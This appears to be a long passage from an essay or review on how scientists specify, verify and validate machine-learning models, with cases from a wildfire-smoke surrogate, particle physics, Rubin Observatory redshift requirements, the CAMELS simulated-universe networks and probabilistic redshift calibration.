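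The team wants to estimate how much wildfire smoke will reduce electricity output over the coming decades, under different climates and different ways of managing forest fuel. Their study area is the Upper Rio Grande Watershed in the southwestern United States. A full simulation of fire and atmosphere takes too long to run for every scenario, so they built a surrogate that predicts a map of smoke from a map of how long ago each place caught fire. They trained and tested it on 7,339 snapshots from the full simulation. They chose two quantities of interest, the area the smoke covers and a proxy for how much light it blocks.

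The appendix contains fifteen ticks and one "N/A". Most ticks come with the number of the section or figure that has the details. The "N/A" is for probabilistic calibration, since the study has no unknown inputs to infer from observations. The team expects that differences in weather may make such calibration necessary in later work.

Morrow and colleagues clearly justify one acceptance criterion. They accept an error of around 1% in the average haze because they expect larger errors from the formulas that convert haze into lost power, so a more accurate surrogate would hardly improve the estimate of lost power.

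The entry for validation is weaker. It is ticked, but the sections it cites contain only tests on held-out simulations, with no measurements of real smoke. By Jakeman and colleagues' definitions, these tests are verification. The sections also don't set a minimum score. For a version of the surrogate with a linear formula, they report a median overlap of 0.61 between predicted and simulated smoke (the area where both have smoke, divided by the area where either does).

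The paper also shows why the quantity of interest has to be chosen before testing. A version with a quadratic formula did slightly better on overlap, at about 0.65, but its error in smoke concentration was 40%, against 29% for the linear version, though the two errors are not calculated in quite the same way. Someone who had not decided between area and concentration could choose either model as the better one after the tests.

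Morrow and colleagues also tested a distribution shift. They trained the linear version only on medium drought and applied it to low and high drought. The overlap fell to about 0.3. For low drought, the model ranked smoky places above clear ones in 63% of pairs, down from 93%, where guessing would get 50%. They describe the shifted model as essentially uninformative and suspect the cause is that its inputs don't include fuel moisture. Their remedy is to train on the full range of scenarios, which they can do because they will choose the scenarios themselves, whereas astronomers can't choose which galaxies exist.

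The checklist saves readers a search, which is what the student wanted in the essay on astronomy papers. But a tick shows only where the paper covers a topic, not how well the model performed, and the team filled in the checklist itself. Safety engineers are stricter about independent checking. The University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems (AMLAS) tells organisations to keep the verification data from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to those cases. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization has published a handbook on qualifying machine learning for space missions, but its handbooks are advisory.

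### Deciding in advance what a surprise will mean

Physicists have discussed statistics at PHYSTAT meetings since January 2000, when the first was held at the particle physics laboratory CERN. At a PHYSTAT meeting on machine learning in September 2024, participants repeatedly asked how the powerful new methods relate to statistical tests. The response was VERaiPHY (Validation & Evaluation for Robust AI in PHYsics), a series of ten articles, mostly by early-career researchers. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026) introduces the series with a common set of definitions.

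Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, describe two things to write down in advance. The first is a *task specification*, which states the scientific question the model will help to answer, the properties the model needs, how well people must understand its workings, and the assumptions that come with its structure. They remark that a simple look-up table would be enough if the only goal were a low squared error.

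Their main example comes from particle colliders, where quarks and gluons produce sprays of particles called jets. Physicists train classifiers to label each jet by its origin, and they often aim for the highest possible accuracy. But the label is usually only a step towards measuring something else, and much of the extra accuracy disappears by the time they make that measurement. A task specification can also state what a model should not learn. For example, physicists train some jet classifiers not to use a jet's mass. A new particle would show up as a bump in the distribution of masses, and a classifier that selected jets by mass could create a false bump.

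The second document is an *intervention plan*, which states what researchers will do after looking inside the model. A common tool for looking inside is the Shapley value, which measures how much one input contributes to a prediction by averaging the change it makes over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the Shapley values show that a model relies on the expected inputs, this confirms only that the model matches expectations, not that it is correct. If they show something unexpected, the researchers can reject the model, investigate further or announce a discovery. Gambhir and colleagues want researchers to set the criteria for this choice before they see the values.

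They compare this to blinded analysis, in which physicists hide the part of the data that contains the answer, settle their method with simulations and other data, and only then look at the hidden part. Without blinding, physicists might keep searching for mistakes until the answer looked right and then stop. Hogg and Villar's two imaginary cosmology experiments had the same problem, because only the surprising one would get a thorough check.

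Gambhir and colleagues illustrate the choice with a program that searches for formulas. Suppose that it analyses gravitational data and returns Newton's formula for the potential energy of two masses with one extra term:

$$V(r) = -\frac{GMm}{r} + \frac{\alpha}{r^3}$$

A physicist who knew only Newton's theory could blame the program for preferring a needlessly complicated formula, lose confidence in the model, or conclude that the theory was incomplete. General relativity adds a term of this form for an orbiting planet, but a physicist who didn't know that could defend any of the three responses and might easily choose the most comfortable one. An intervention plan might commit the physicist to repeating the search on another planet's orbit and to taking the extra term seriously only if it reappeared.

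The article contains questions for researchers to answer but no completed plan, so it is hard to judge how well the idea works in practice. One question that is still useful is whether anything the researchers could find inside the model would change what they do next. If nothing would, Gambhir and colleagues doubt that they need to look.

### When a model may be wrong

Another article in the series, by Grosso and colleagues, contains the rule on tolerable errors from the discussion of where machine learning is safe. The rule sorts errors by their effect on the final result.

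A jet classifier that keeps 60% of the interesting jets instead of 80% makes an experiment less sensitive, but the result is still valid if the physicists account for the lower efficiency. If it lets through the same amount of background as the 80% classifier, the statistical significance is proportional to the efficiency times the square root of the amount of data. The weaker classifier then needs $(80/60)^2 \approx 1.8$ times as much data to reach the same significance.

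Other errors bias the result but can be corrected. For example, a network that simulates a particle detector may produce the highest energies too rarely. Physicists can still use it if they correct its output against real data from regions where they expect nothing new. Grosso and colleagues require that the correction use data not used in training, that it reduce the differences between the output and the real data to less than the statistical uncertainty, and that the remaining uncertainty be carried through to the final result.

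They never accept errors that escape the standard checks. For example, a classifier may learn to exploit differences between simulated and real data. It then does well in every test on simulations and fails unpredictably on real data. Errors can also build up when one biased model generates the training data for another.

The same fault can fall under any of these headings, depending on what the researchers know. A classifier's 60% efficiency is harmless if it is constant. If it varies with the number of simultaneous collisions, physicists can correct for the variation if they have measured it. If the simulation gets the variation wrong and nobody has checked, the correction introduces a bias. A team therefore can't use the rule to decide whether a particular model is acceptable, because the worst kind of error, by definition, doesn't show up in the team's standard tests. The rule is more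 useful during planning, as a reason to list the ways simulation and reality might differ and to design a test for each.

### From dark energy to a redshift limit

The Rubin Observatory's requirements are much more specific. They come from Ivezić (2018), in *The LSST System Science Requirements Document*, where LSST stands for Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, the project's name at the time. One goal of its ten-year survey is to study dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, by measuring how distance increases with redshift. The document sets a target accuracy of 1–2% in distance for redshifts between 0.3 and 3.0. This requires redshifts from colours for about four billion galaxies, down to a brightness limit of magnitude 25 in one of Rubin's filters, and the estimates have to meet three limits:

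- The scatter, meaning the root-mean-square error, must be below $0.02(1+z)$, where $z$ is the redshift.
- Fewer than 10% of galaxies may be outliers, with errors of more than three times the typical scatter.
- The bias, meaning the average error, must be below $0.003(1+z)$.

The document goes straight from the distance goal to these limits, but a rough calculation shows how they are connected. If the redshifts are wrong by $\delta z$ on average, the distance $D$ is wrong by a fraction

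$$\frac{\delta D}{D} \approx \frac{c\,\delta z}{H(z)\,D(z)}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $H(z)$ is the expansion rate at redshift $z$. In a standard model of the universe with 30% matter, a bias right at the limit changes the distance by 1.2% at redshift 0.3 and by 0.4% at redshift 1. For the nearest galaxies, then, the bias limit could hardly be looser without missing the goal. A scatter of $0.02(1+z)$ changes the distance of a single galaxy at redshift 0.3 by 8%, but random errors largely cancel in an average over millions of galaxies.

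The limits on bias and outliers are stated as separate numbers, but they interact because outliers also shift the average error. In the earlier example, a galaxy's colours fit redshifts of both 0.3 and 2.5. If the true value is 0.3 and the estimate is 2.5, the error is 2.2, or $1.7(1+z)$. If 1% of galaxies had this error, the average would shift by $0.017(1+z)$, nearly six times the bias limit, even though the outlier limit allows 10%. Ivezić also calls for methods to reject most of the outliers and to describe the effects of those that remain. A team that uses the three limits has to state whether it calculates the bias before or after rejecting outliers, because that choice could determine whether an estimator passes.

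The limits have also varied over time. *LSST Science Book, Version 2.0* (2009) required a scatter below 0.05 and gave 0.02 only as a goal. It also allowed a bias of 0.01 in analyses that combined two particular methods. An estimator with a scatter of 0.04 would have met the 2009 requirement but would fail the 2018 one. Anyone can see the change because the 2018 document includes a record of its revisions, and changes to it require approval.

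The Dark Energy Science Collaboration, which will use the survey to study dark energy, has its own requirements (LSST DESC 2018). It started from a target for its final result, a "figure of merit" above 500. This number rises as the data constrain theories of dark energy more tightly. The collaboration then worked out an error budget, which limits how much each source of error may contribute. For each group of galaxies used to map dark matter, it must know the average redshift to within $0.002(1+z)$ in the first year of data and $0.001(1+z)$ after ten years. The limit tightens for the same reason that small biases matter in Hogg and Villar's large catalogues. The document also requires a blinded analysis.

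These limits apply to how well the collaboration *knows* the average redshift. An estimator with a larger bias would be acceptable if someone could measure the bias accurately and subtract it, as in Grosso and colleagues' second kind of error.

Meeting even the general limits is hard. *Learning Spectral Templates for Photometric Redshift Estimation from Broadband Photometry* (2020) evaluates one method against them on a test set of 20,496 galaxies. Between redshifts 0.3 and 1.2, the method met the limit on outliers and nearly met the limit on bias, but its scatter was about twice the allowed value. Beyond redshift 1.2, it missed all three limits. The paper reports each measure as a function of redshift, so readers can see where the method falls short. An average over the whole range would have hidden this.

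Rubin also plans to publish redshift estimates in its own catalogue. According to Graham, Bosch and Guy's *A Roadmap to Photometric Redshifts for the LSST Object Catalog*, these will at first meet a set of minimum scientific attributes and serve the widest possible variety of uses. Serving many uses is sensible for a public catalogue, but it conflicts with the advice to specify one purpose and test for it. Users with stricter needs will have to run their own tests.

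In January 2026, the Dark Energy Science Collaboration published a broader plan for machine learning, *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues, 2026). It recommends common guidelines on reproducibility, validation checks and records of where data came from. It also proposes validation standards for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that scientists adapt to many tasks. The tests would cover calibration, sensitivity to biased training data, and performance on data from a different time, part of the sky or survey. For redshifts, the collaboration already has RAIL, a software library that runs many estimators on the same simulated data and scores them the same way.

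The proposed standards have no thresholds yet, and thresholds will be harder to set than they were for redshifts, because a model that may later serve many scientific goals has no single goal from which to derive an error limit. It would make more sense to set limits separately for each use and treat the general tests as a first filter.

### Can exploratory research have a specification?

Some scientists might object that written specifications suit only projects where researchers know what they are looking for. Nobody can write an acceptance criterion for an unknown kind of object, and a rigid plan might lead researchers to discard an important anomaly. Much good science also changes direction. Jakeman and colleagues themselves describe modelling as iterative and allow researchers to simplify their objectives when validation goes badly.

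Grosso and colleagues answer part of this objection by separating suggestions from claims. Like Hogg and Villar, they tolerate mistakes in a search for oddities as long as someone confirms its findings independently. The reason is statistical. Suppose that a program examines 1,000 independent regions of data and flags anything that would occur by chance once in 1,000 tries. Even if there is nothing to find, the probability of at least one flag is

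$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If the researchers test the flagged region again on the same data, it will look just as impressive, because they chose it for how it looked in those data. In new data, the chance that this one region passes again by luck is one in 1,000. When no new data exist, researchers can correct for the number of places they searched, but that number is hard to count when the model is flexible and the analyst tried many things.

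This reply works well where data keep arriving, as they do at particle colliders and in Rubin's nightly alerts. It works less well in cosmology, because there is only one observable universe and there may be no second data set to confirm a pattern on its largest scales. Researchers can hold back part of the sky in advance, but this makes the search less sensitive.

Simplifying the objectives after a failed validation is riskier. It is reasonable if the team states the new objective and tests it on fresh data. If the team reuses the old test data, it has in effect chosen the criterion to fit the result. So exploratory researchers can specify how they will confirm a finding without having to specify what they will find, and can keep a dated record of every change, as Rubin does.

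### A worked specification

The table below shows what a short specification could look like for a model that estimates redshifts from Rubin's colours. The model is meant to find the average redshift of groups of galaxies for a study of dark energy. The three main limits are Rubin's, and the other choices are examples.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Ideal | For each galaxy, the correct probability of every possible redshift given its colours, so that the average for any group of galaxies is also correct |
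| Design | A network that outputs a probability for each of many narrow redshift ranges; the logarithmic score as its loss; training galaxies with redshifts from spectra, weighted to match the survey's mix of colours and brightness; ten copies with different random seeds |
| Acceptance criteria | In every redshift interval of width 0.1, on at least 400 galaxies that the developers have not seen: scatter below $0.02(1+z)$, outliers below 10%, and bias below $0.003(1+z)$ after the same rejection of outliers as in the survey; a better logarithmic score than an estimator that ignores colours |
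| Operating range | Redshifts from 0.3 to 3.0, magnitudes brighter than 25, and only colours that the test galaxies cover |
| Action on failure | If up to five intervals fail, exclude them before anyone sees the dark-energy result; if more fail, retrain and test on new galaxies; never change the limits after a test |

The figure of 400 comes from the bias limit. With a scatter of 0.02, the average error of 400 galaxies has a statistical uncertainty of $0.02/\sqrt{400} = 0.001$, a third of the limit. With 27 intervals, the team needs at least 10,800 test galaxies. The comparison with an estimator that ignores colours is needed because such an estimator can do very well on some calibration tests.

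The operating range will probably cause the most trouble. Spectra are scarce for faint and distant galaxies, so the test galaxies may not cover many of the colours in the survey, and the model would not be approved for galaxies with those colours. Ivezić suggests two other sources of evidence: redshifts from images in many more filters, and the positions of galaxies on the sky. Positions help because galaxies cluster. If a group of faint galaxies tends to lie close to bright ones with known redshifts, many of the faint ones are probably at the same distance as the bright ones. This can reveal an error in a group's average redshift without a spectrum for any of its members, but it can't show which galaxies have the wrong redshifts.

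## Experiments on simulated universes: the CAMELS networks

A redshift estimator can learn from galaxies with measured redshifts, but a network that estimates the universe's matter density has no such examples, because we can observe only one universe and it has only one matter density. Simulations have to supply the training examples and most of the tests. CAMELS, the student essay's example, is a suite of such simulated universes. Its designers described a demanding test for these networks, which several networks later failed.

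### Thousands of universes, several codes

*The CAMELS project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Anglés-Alcázar and colleagues, 2020) presents 4,233 simulations. Each follows a cube of space, now about 120 million light-years on a side, from early times to the present. Of these, 2,049 model only gravity, and the other 2,184 also model gas, stars and black holes. *The CAMELS project* (2022) describes the team's later release of more than 350 terabytes of data.

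Two of the quantities that vary are cosmological. The matter density, $\Omega_m$, is the share of the universe's energy that is matter, and it runs from 0.1 to 0.5, while $\sigma_8$ measures how clumpy the matter is. Four more numbers set the strength of *feedback*, the process in which exploding stars and black holes push gas around and out of galaxies. For each of the two original codes, 1,000 simulations vary all six numbers at once, along with the random starting conditions. Smaller sets vary one number at a time, vary only the starting conditions, or use extreme feedback strengths.

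Feedback needs this treatment because the simulations cannot compute it directly. They represent gas as lumps that each start with the mass of about 19 million suns, so a single exploding star is far too small to appear. Programmers replace such processes with approximate formulas, called *subgrid models*, and tune them until the simulated galaxies look realistic. The original suites, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, use different subgrid models and different methods of computing how gas flows. Even feedback settings with the same name do different things. One controls the energy of the winds from galaxies in IllustrisTNG but the mass of those winds in SIMBA.

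Varying the feedback settings covers some of the uncertainty within one team's model of galaxy formation, and using a second code shows how much the results depend on the choice of model. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues therefore proposed "a more stringent test", which is to train a network on simulations from one code and check whether it recovers the right cosmology from the other's.

### The ideal and the loss

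Ideally, such a network would take observed galaxies, or observed gas, and return the correct posterior for the matter density of the real universe. The design is much narrower. The network has to approximate a function on examples from one code, usually with a loss like the one that Villanueva-Domingo and Villaescusa-Navarro (2022), in *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs*, write out:

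$$L = \log \sum_i (\theta_i-\mu_i)^2 + \log \sum_i \left[(\theta_i-\mu_i)^2-\sigma_i^2\right]^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the true matter density in example $i$, and the network outputs $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. The first sum is the ordinary squared error, so the best $\mu_i$ is again the posterior mean. The second sum treats $\sigma_i^2$ as a prediction of the squared error of $\mu_i$, so the best $\sigma_i^2$ is the average of that squared error, which is the posterior variance. A perfectly trained network therefore returns the posterior's mean and standard deviation, whatever shape the posterior has.

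This posterior applies to a hypothetical universe drawn at random from one code's simulations, with every matter density from 0.1 to 0.5 equally likely. The loss does not depend on real galaxies or on any other code.

A network that learned nothing would always output 0.3, the middle of the range, with an average relative error of 44%. Its error would be the same on every code, so in a sense it would transfer perfectly. A cross-code test is therefore informative only when combined with an accuracy requirement, and the original proposal for the test did not include a threshold for transfer or accuracy.

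### Passing one test and failing the next

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the simulations from one code into groups, for example 850 for training, 100 for choosing settings and 50 for testing. All the galaxies from one simulation go into the same group, because they may share features that would give the answer away.
2. Train the network and choose its settings.
3. Apply it to the 50 held-out simulations from the same code.
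4. Apply the same network, unchanged, to simulations from another code, and compare its outputs with the known matter densities.

Step 3 is verification. Step 4 is practice for validation, because it imitates the move from simulated to real galaxies in a setting where the right answer is known.

Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, used the procedure to test whether the properties of a single galaxy could reveal the matter density of its universe. Their inputs included the mass of a galaxy's stars, its content of heavy elements and its maximum circular velocity, the highest speed of any circular orbit in it. On held-out IllustrisTNG simulations, the typical error in the matter density was 0.034, and the network's estimated uncertainty averaged 10.5% of the predicted value. A network trained and tested on SIMBA did nearly as well. But each network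 gave the wrong matter density for most of the simulations when tested on the other code's galaxies, and cutting the inputs to three did not help.

The team has a plausible physical explanation for why the networks succeed when tested on the same code they were trained on. A universe with more matter has more dark matter in each galaxy, so stars and gas orbit faster in a galaxy with a given mass of stars. IllustrisTNG and SIMBA both show this trend, but their galaxies have different combinations of properties, so a rule fitted to one set gives wrong answers on the other.

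The training simulations all have the same density of ordinary matter, 0.049, so a network that measures the ratio of ordinary to total matter would get the same score as one that measures total matter. This is a case of underspecification. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues ran six extra simulations with other densities of ordinary matter, and the ratio seemed to fit the galaxies better. If the network does use the ratio, and the true density of ordinary matter were 10% higher than in the simulations, its estimate of total matter would be about 9% too low. Testing on SIMBA could not reveal this error, because SIMBA uses the same density of ordinary matter.

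Villanueva-Domingo and Villaescusa-Navarro gave about 1,000 galaxies at a time to a *graph neural network*. This kind of network treats each galaxy as a point, links points closer together than a set distance, and repeatedly updates the numbers attached to each point using its neighbours. They designed it so that rotating or shifting the whole cube would not change the answer.

| Information about each galaxy | Average error on the same code | Average error on the other code |
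|---|---|---|
| Position | 12–13% | up to about 20% |
| Position, stellar mass, radius, heavy elements | 6–8% | up to about 20% |
| All of these and maximum circular velocity | 3.5–4.7% | can exceed 20% |

Networks lower in the table do better on the same-code test but not on the other code. A team that chose its inputs by the same-code test alone would pick those in the last row, which give the worst results on the other code.

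Villanueva-Domingo and Villaescusa-Navarro found the failure in the first row more worrying, because positions should depend less on the details of galaxy formation. They suspect it comes from the small galaxies, whose number and arrangement are sensitive to feedback. SIMBA cubes contain 1,200 galaxies on average and IllustrisTNG cubes only 700. The errors fit this suspicion, because the number of galaxies was one of the network's inputs and tends to rise with the matter density within a code. If the network relied partly on this number, it would overestimate the matter density in SIMBA after training on IllustrisTNG and underestimate it in IllustrisTNG after training on SIMBA, as it did.

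In a separate experiment, they trained a graph network to compute the power spectrum, a standard measure of how strongly galaxies cluster on each scale. Its average error on CAMELS galaxies was about 3.5%. On artificial patterns of points, the network predicted roughly the same large-scale power for every pattern, and the prediction was usually wrong. The network linked only galaxies that were close together, so it had probably estimated large-scale clustering from small-scale clustering, using a relationship that holds in CAMELS but not in general.

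### More codes and fewer outliers

A natural response is to use more codes. *Cosmology with one galaxy?* (Echeverri, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same main title, trained separate single-galaxy networks on IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and a third suite, Astrid. Each network was tested on all three and on a fourth suite, Magneticum, which had too few simulations for training. The Astrid network had an average uncertainty of about 11% on Astrid galaxies. None of the networks was reliable on the suites it hadn't been trained on.

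The team then looked at individual galaxies. For each one they calculated

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

and counted it as an outlier if the result was 7 or more, meaning that the error was at least 2.6 times the stated uncertainty. If the errors followed a bell curve of the stated width, this would happen for about 0.8% of galaxies. For the Astrid network it happened for fewer than 1% of Astrid galaxies, but for 11% of those from IllustrisTNG, 26% from SIMBA and 30% from Magneticum.

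Without the outliers, the networks trained on Astrid and IllustrisTNG did well on most simulations. They still failed on Magneticum when the matter density was above about 0.3, and the SIMBA network still overestimated low densities. Echeverri and colleagues call the outliers a relatively small fraction, but 30% is substantial. Discarding the galaxies with the worst errors also necessarily improves the average, and it can't be done for real galaxies because the right answer is unknown.

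The worst outliers from the other three codes had properties that were rare or absent among the Astrid training galaxies. Astronomers could therefore flag unusual galaxies in real data without knowing the matter density, although the team says its evidence for this is not rigorous.

Training on two codes together did not solve the problem either, because those networks worked on both training codes but failed on a third. Echeverri and colleagues suggest this is because a network can identify which code a galaxy came from and then apply a separate rule for that code, which would leave it with no rule for a new one.

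### Removing what differs between codes

The more successful attempts gave the network less information. Shao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Robust field-level inference of cosmological parameters with dark matter halos*, began with an easier problem, using simulations that model only gravity and looking at *halos*, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. Different gravity codes solve the same equations, so if a network failed to transfer from one code to another, the failure would have to come from numerical differences.

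They trained only on a code called Gadget. With the halos' positions alone, the average error on held-out Gadget simulations was 10.1%. Adding their speeds reduced it to 5.6%. The network with speeds also worked on five other gravity codes, and then, to the team's surprise, on halos from four codes with gas and feedback. (For two of the nine codes there was only one simulation to test.)

One important choice in the training data was to leave out the halos' masses when estimating the matter density. A simulation represents matter with a fixed number of particles, so in a universe with more matter every particle is heavier. If each catalogue included all halos above, for example, 100 particles, the mass of the lightest halo would reveal the matter density almost exactly. A model that relied on this would score very well on simulations but be useless on real observations.

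The second choice was to vary which halos the network received. For each simulation, the team made 20 catalogues, each with a minimum halo mass chosen at random between 100 and 700 particle masses. The number of halos was then a poor guide to the matter density. An earlier version of the network, trained on one catalogue per simulation, had not transferred, and Shao and colleagues call the random minimum crucial.

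They also added each halo's maximum circular velocity and its concentration, which measures how tightly its mass is packed. With these inputs, the networks extracted more information but no longer worked on simulations from other gravity codes. The codes may give different results on such small scales, so a network can learn numerical details of Gadget along with the physics.

de Santi, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust field-level likelihood-free inference with galaxies*, returned to galaxies with these lessons. They kept only the positions and the velocities along one direction, and again made several catalogues per simulation with different minimum masses. IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid supplied training data, while Magneticum and a fifth suite, SWIFT-EAGLE, served only for testing. SWIFT-EAGLE also used a different program to decide which clumps of matter count as galaxies.

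The precision was about 12%, and the result held across all five codes, including Magneticum, on which the single-galaxy networks had failed. It also held for 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations in which 28 numbers varied. One of them was the density of ordinary matter, so this test covered the hidden choice in the single-galaxy work. Transfer across codes came with lower accuracy. The error was roughly three times the 4% or so that the earlier graph networks had on their own code when they used every available property.

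De Santi and colleagues conclude that the network has probably learned a physical relation that does not depend on how galaxies form. The tests support this for the codes they used, but they took positions and velocities straight from the simulations and left observational errors for later work. These errors are large for real galaxies. A redshift combines a galaxy's own motion with the expansion of the universe, and separating the two requires an independent distance. At 100 megaparsecs (about 330 million light-years), the expansion contributes roughly 7,000 kilometres per second, so a 10% error in the distance changes the inferred motion by 700 kilometres per second, more than the typical motion itself.

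### Towards real surveys

The single-galaxy networks had a similar problem with their inputs, because surveys cannot easily measure the maximum circular velocity of large numbers of galaxies. *Cosmology with Galaxy Photometry Alone* (2023) instead uses the brightness of galaxies through optical filters, which surveys do record, and neural networks turn these brightnesses into a posterior for the cosmological parameters. This brings the design closer to the ideal, but the link from brightness to cosmology still comes from simulations, so the results still depend on the simulation code.

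Later work includes *Cosmology with one galaxy* (February 2026), which replaces the network with compact formulas that relate the matter density to a galaxy's properties. A formula is easier to examine than a network, but according to the paper, the physical origin of the relation is still not fully understood, which has limited its acceptance. *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification* (November 2026) applies the cross-code test to a different task. It tests how well networks that label each galaxy by its surroundings in the web of matter that fills the universe transfer between IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid. Six years after the CAMELS team proposed transfer between codes, researchers still have to test it for each new task.

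### Detecting a wrong simulation

The cross-code test is one of many ways to look for misspecification. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues divide misspecification into four types: *structural* (the physical theory is incomplete), *numerical* (the computation is too coarse), *distributional* (the assumed statistics, such as the shape of the noise, are wrong) and *observational* (the instrument or the selection of objects behaves differently than assumed). They class subgrid models as numerical misspecification, though one that leaves out an important process would also be structurally wrong.

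They group the methods of detection into three families. *Closure tests* check whether a method recovers the known answer from artificial data. Testing a CAMELS network on held-out simulations from the same code that produced its training data is a closure test, and cannot reveal an error in that code. *Data splitting* divides the data by a physically meaningful criterion, such as energy or experiment, instead of at random. The cross-code test applies the same principle to simulations.

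*Goodness-of-fit tests* compare the simulations with real observations. One version trains a second network to tell simulated galaxies from real ones. If it does better than chance on examples it has not seen, the simulation is detectably wrong. Scientists can run this test without knowing the true matter density, so they can use it where the cross-code test cannot be applied. However, it does not show whether the difference affects the inferred density. IllustrisTNG and SIMBA galaxies are easy to tell apart by their properties, yet de Santi and colleagues' network works on both because it does not use most of those properties. A simulation could also fit the observations well and still lead to a wrong density, because changing the matter density and the feedback together might leave the observations nearly unchanged.

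### Living with a wrong simulation

The best remedy is to fix the simulation. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe four strategies for cases where this is impossible, and CAMELS shows the limits of each.

- **Widen the uncertainty.** If networks trained on two codes give 0.28 and 0.34 for the same galaxies, astronomers could report 0.31 with an extra uncertainty of 0.03. But two codes are not a random sample of all possible codes, so nobody can say how often the truth would lie within that range.
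- **Correct the simulation.** Giving some simulated galaxies more weight can make the whole set resemble the real one. It cannot create kinds of galaxies that the simulation never produces, which is a serious limitation when the galaxies of two codes only partly overlap.
- **Avoid the unreliable features.** Shao and de Santi took this route. Leaving a feature out may not be enough, because a flexible network can sometimes reconstruct it from the others.
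- **Learn from real data.** This works well for backgrounds in particle physics. It cannot replace the simulations here, because there are no real universes with other matter densities to learn from.

The review also recommends training on several simulators at once, since this generally pushes a network towards features that are stable across them. Echeverri and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample, at least for two codes and inputs that reveal which code produced them. More codes might help, but each requires thousands of simulations. Another option is *domain adaptation*, which trains the network to depend less on where the data came from. *Domain Adaptive Graph Neural Networks for Constraining Cosmological Parameters* (2023) applies it to galaxy catalogues from IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, though the real sky may still resemble neither.

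If researchers try many sets of inputs and keep the one that works on every simulation code, they need a code they haven't used yet for the final test, just as they would need fresh test data.

### Errors that all the codes share

Suppose that a network relies on some feature of galaxies, and that at a given matter density the feature has the value $T$ in nature. In code $c$ its value is

$$T_c = T + s + d_c$$

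where $s$ is an error common to all the codes and $d_c$ is specific to one. When researchers train the network on code A and test it on code B, the feature is off by $d_B - d_A$. When they apply it to the real sky, the feature is off by $-(s + d_A)$. The shared error cancels in every comparison between codes, so even perfect agreement among a hundred codes would not limit its size.

The CAMELS codes have much in common. Astrid and Magneticum run on descendants of Gadget, and SIMBA computes gravity with a modified version of Gadget's method. IllustrisTNG and Magneticum base their treatment of star-forming gas on the same 2003 model. The main suites use cubes of the same size and similar resolution, and they treat neutrinos as massless, although real neutrinos have mass. This error probably has little effect here, but no cross-code test in CAMELS could reveal it.

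Even if the codes shared no errors, there would still be few of them to test on. If a network passed on four codes other than its own, and those four were a random sample of all plausible codes, then by the formula for clean tests it could still fail on up to $1 - 0.05^{1/4}$, or 53%, of the rest. Echeverri and colleagues also warn from experience that success on three codes does not guarantee success on a new one.

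Only observations can reveal a shared error. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues envisage applying a network that transfers to real galaxies and comparing the result with the matter density from other methods, such as the cosmic microwave background. Those methods give about 0.3, which is also the middle of the CAMELS range and therefore what a network would output if it extracted no useful information from its inputs. Agreement would mean little unless the network also gave a small, trustworthy uncertainty. Retraining on a different range would help to separate the two cases. With matter densities from 0.1 to 0.7, an uninformative network would output 0.4, while one that inferred the density from the galaxies' properties should still give about 0.3.

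## Experiments on reported probabilities: redshifts and gravitational waves

The CAMELS networks report an uncertainty with every matter density, but it was often much too small for galaxies simulated with an unfamiliar code. Many other scientific models report a whole probability distribution, so their ideal specification is a correct posterior. A single observation can't show whether a model meets that specification. If a model gives a galaxy a 30% chance of lying beyond redshift 1, and a spectrum then shows that it does, the 30% may still have been right. Scientists therefore test reported probabilities over many cases, but a model that ignores the data can pass some of the most common tests.

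### Eleven redshift codes and a control

Schmidt, Malz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches for The Rubin Observatory*, compared twelve ways of turning a galaxy's colours into a probability for every redshift. Three compare the colours with a library of template spectra, and eight learn from example galaxies, in one case with the help of templates. The twelfth, trainZ, ignores the colours and gives every galaxy the same answer, the distribution of redshifts in the training set. The team included it as a control, and no survey would use it to find a galaxy's distance.

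The galaxies came from the Buzzard simulation, with the brightness errors expected from Rubin after ten years. Each learning code received 44,404 galaxies with their true redshifts. The test set contained 399,356 more, whose redshifts the team kept hidden. Both sets were random samples of the same population, so there was no distribution shift, and the template codes received spectra that represented the simulated galaxies well. Any errors in the results therefore came mainly from the codes.

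These conditions were much easier than real ones. The simulation had no stars or active galaxies, and every spectrum was a mixture of the same five components. The team also had to remove all galaxies beyond redshift 2 because of a mistake in the simulated colours. This largely eliminated the confusion between nearby and very distant galaxies, such as the earlier example of a galaxy that could be at redshift 0.3 or 2.5.

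### The probability integral transform

The standard test of such distributions uses the *probability integral transform*, or PIT. For each test galaxy, one adds up the probability that the code assigned to redshifts below the true one:

$$u = \int_0^{z_{\text{true}}} \hat{p}(z)\,dz$$

If the code gave a 20% chance to redshifts below the true value, $u$ is 0.2. If the distributions are correct, a histogram of $u$ for all the galaxies should be flat, with a tenth of the galaxies below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Distributions that are too narrow produce too many values near 0 and 1, and ones that are too wide produce too many in the middle. If a code's redshifts are too low or too high overall, the histogram slopes.

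In the test, four codes gave distributions that were too wide and one gave distributions that were too narrow. All five have an adjustable setting for smoothing, which may explain the errors. The comparison also drew attention to apparent programming errors in how two of the template codes, EAZY and LePhare, combine the probabilities of different templates.

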